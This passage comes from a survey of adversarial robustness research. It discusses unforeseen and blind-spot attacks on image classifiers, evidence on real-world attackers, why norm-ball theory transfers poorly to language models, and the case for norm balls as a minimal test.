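The extra term helped in every row without reducing accuracy under the training attack, so the improvement did not come from making the network worse on S. The predicted direction was therefore correct, and the difference in loss between the training attack and larger attacks also shrank as λ grew. But the resulting accuracies are still very low. A network that gives every picture the same label would score 10% in the last column, and the two ℓ∞-trained networks did only slightly better while losing 10 and 13 points of clean accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 also became marginally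 worse when the only additional attack was a Euclidean one (24.38%, down from 24.94%).

Kaufmann and colleagues independently tested the term on 100 ImageNet classes. They combined it with perceptual adversarial training, which limits perturbations by an estimate of how different two pictures look to people. Average accuracy under their unforeseen attacks rose from 26.2% to 29.5%. The bound has thus led to a useful training method, but Dai and colleagues concede that the bound can be quite loose and may not predict the loss under an unforeseen attack well.

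### Inputs far from the training data

Generalization guarantees assume that test images come from the same source as training images. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied images that meet this assumption only loosely. They used the adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues released, and trained a similar network on FashionMNIST.

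They first measured how far each test picture lies from the training set. They used a network to convert the pictures into features, then averaged the distances from the test picture's features to those of its five nearest training pictures. In all three datasets, attacks on correctly classified test pictures succeeded more often when the pictures were farther from the training set. The pattern was similar whether the features came from an ordinary or an adversarially trained network. The correlation does not establish that distance makes the attacks succeed, because distant pictures may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

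They then slightly changed the contrast and brightness of the test digits, replacing each pixel value x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, with αx + β. Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 98%, and people could still read the digits easily. But with α = 0.9 and β = 0, attacks within the usual limit of 0.3 succeeded on 75.2% of the altered digits, compared with 9.7% of the originals. Since this change reduces the contrast by a tenth, the limit should arguably also fall by a tenth, to 0.27. Only 15.2% of attacks succeeded within that limit.

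This large difference between 0.27 and 0.3 suggests a simpler explanation than distance from the training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background of an original digit is 0, and the attacker can raise it to 0.3. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, the background starts at 0.05, so the attacker can raise it to 0.35, a background level that never occurred in training. The third column of the table below gives this maximum, calculated from α, β and the limit.

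| α and β | Attack limit | Highest background value | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% |
| 0.7 and 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 99.95% |

Across all 13 combinations that Zhang and colleagues report for MNIST, the success rate never falls as this value rises. This fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that their MNIST networks learn thresholding filters, which would stop working once the background can cross the threshold. The combined change from the original digit also exceeds 0.3. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the features of the altered digits were hardly any further from the training set than those of the originals. The experiment shows that the network's robustness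 depends closely on its training conditions, but it is weak evidence that distance from the training set causes the attacks to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures lie in such blind spots, and concluded that adversarial training cannot scale to complicated datasets because no practical amount of data would cover the blind spots. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen above 70% with the help of generated pictures. This contradicts the most pessimistic reading of their conclusion but is consistent with the idea that filling gaps in the training data improves robustness.

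### Attackers outside the laboratory

Small norm balls are meant to capture changes that people would not notice. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real application in which an attacker would need to make such small changes, and could not find a compelling one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or refilm the picture to evade automatic detection, because viewers will tolerate the result. Spammers and malware writers can build their inputs from scratch, as long as the message or program still works. Even when an attacker does want to be subtle, the norm is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is, since shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible but usually produces a large change in any of the standard norms.

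A common motivating example is a stop sign altered to deceive a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier and more reliable. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Evidence from companies supports this view. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no incident based on adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse. The paper also examined phishing pages from a commercial deep-learning detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training set, and a closer look at some of the others revealed tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only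 on their knowledge of phishing.

In practice, the attacker's target is also a larger system than a single classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, so an attacker has to get past all of them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still considers gradient attacks impractical, because outsiders cannot see the model's gradients and because the features of network traffic constrain one another.

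A lack of recorded incidents is limited evidence, because victims may not detect an attack or report how it worked. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove their claim. Attackers may also turn to gradients when simpler methods stop working, and anyone can compute the gradients of a model whose weights are public. These objections matter more for security planning than for testing the theory, since a theorem can describe how a network responds to a perturbation that no real attacker would compute.

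### Language models

The mismatch is greater for language models. Their inputs are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is no equivalent of raising a pixel value by 1/255. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and no search can check more than a tiny fraction of them. Researchers can make small continuous changes to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but most of the resulting vectors don't correspond to any text.

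There is also no agreed distance between texts. Inserting "not" changes one word and can reverse the meaning of a request, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues' argument applies here too, because a distance that always matched meaning would already solve much of the problem of understanding the text. In a conversation, a user chooses each message after reading the previous reply, so the attacker chooses a strategy for the whole exchange and has no fixed starting text to perturb.

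Most of the theorems discussed so far need a new definition of the threat model before they apply to this setting. The universal law of robustness and the Gaussian lower bound depend on the geometry of continuous inputs, and the spectral bounds depend on the size of a perturbation. The learnability theorems are more general because they allow any perturbation set. To apply them here, one could define an example as a request together with every permitted conversation that makes it, and call the model's behaviour wrong if any of those conversations leads to an unacceptable reply.

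Such a guarantee would have little practical use. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights belongs to a finite class, so the counting argument used earlier for a Wide ResNet requires more than 700 billion examples to guarantee a robust risk of at most 0.1. Training would also have to succeed against every permitted conversation for each example. If the attacker may replace any request with any other, only a model that treats all requests alike can be robust, as Montasser and colleagues' extreme case illustrates for classifiers. A model that refuses every request would meet this condition but would not be useful.

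On CIFAR-10, larger networks and adversarial training both improved robustness, but those experiments limited the attacker to a fixed norm ball. The theorems give no reason to expect gains of the same size from either in language models, so only experiments with language models can show how large any gains would be.

### The case for the norm ball

Defenders of the norm ball can accept most of these criticisms because they need it only as a minimal test. If an attacker can make any change within 8/255, as well as others, the robust risk is at least as high as it is for the 8/255 box alone. A network that fails inside the box therefore cannot be guaranteed to resist all inconspicuous changes. The box is also defined precisely enough for a theorem and an experiment to be about the same quantity, which is hard with "any picture that still looks like a frog". A theory that cannot predict robustness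 inside the box is unlikely to predict it for a larger, vaguer set.

This argument is most useful for impossibility results. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learner can be robust with too few examples, and their result also holds for every attacker with more options than the one in their proof. Guarantees of robustness carry over only to attackers with fewer options.

The argument holds only if the box is small enough that the true class stays the same inside it and the broader threat model contains the box. At 0.3, the box is too large for many MNIST digits. An attacker who can only warp a picture cannot reach most of the box, so a network may fail the ℓ∞ test and still withstand that attacker fairly often. The ordinarily trained ConvNeXt-V2 network had 0.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but 39.1% under elastic distortion. A defender who expects only such distortions does not need a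 network that passes the norm-ball test, and training for it may not justify the loss of clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about a stop sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.
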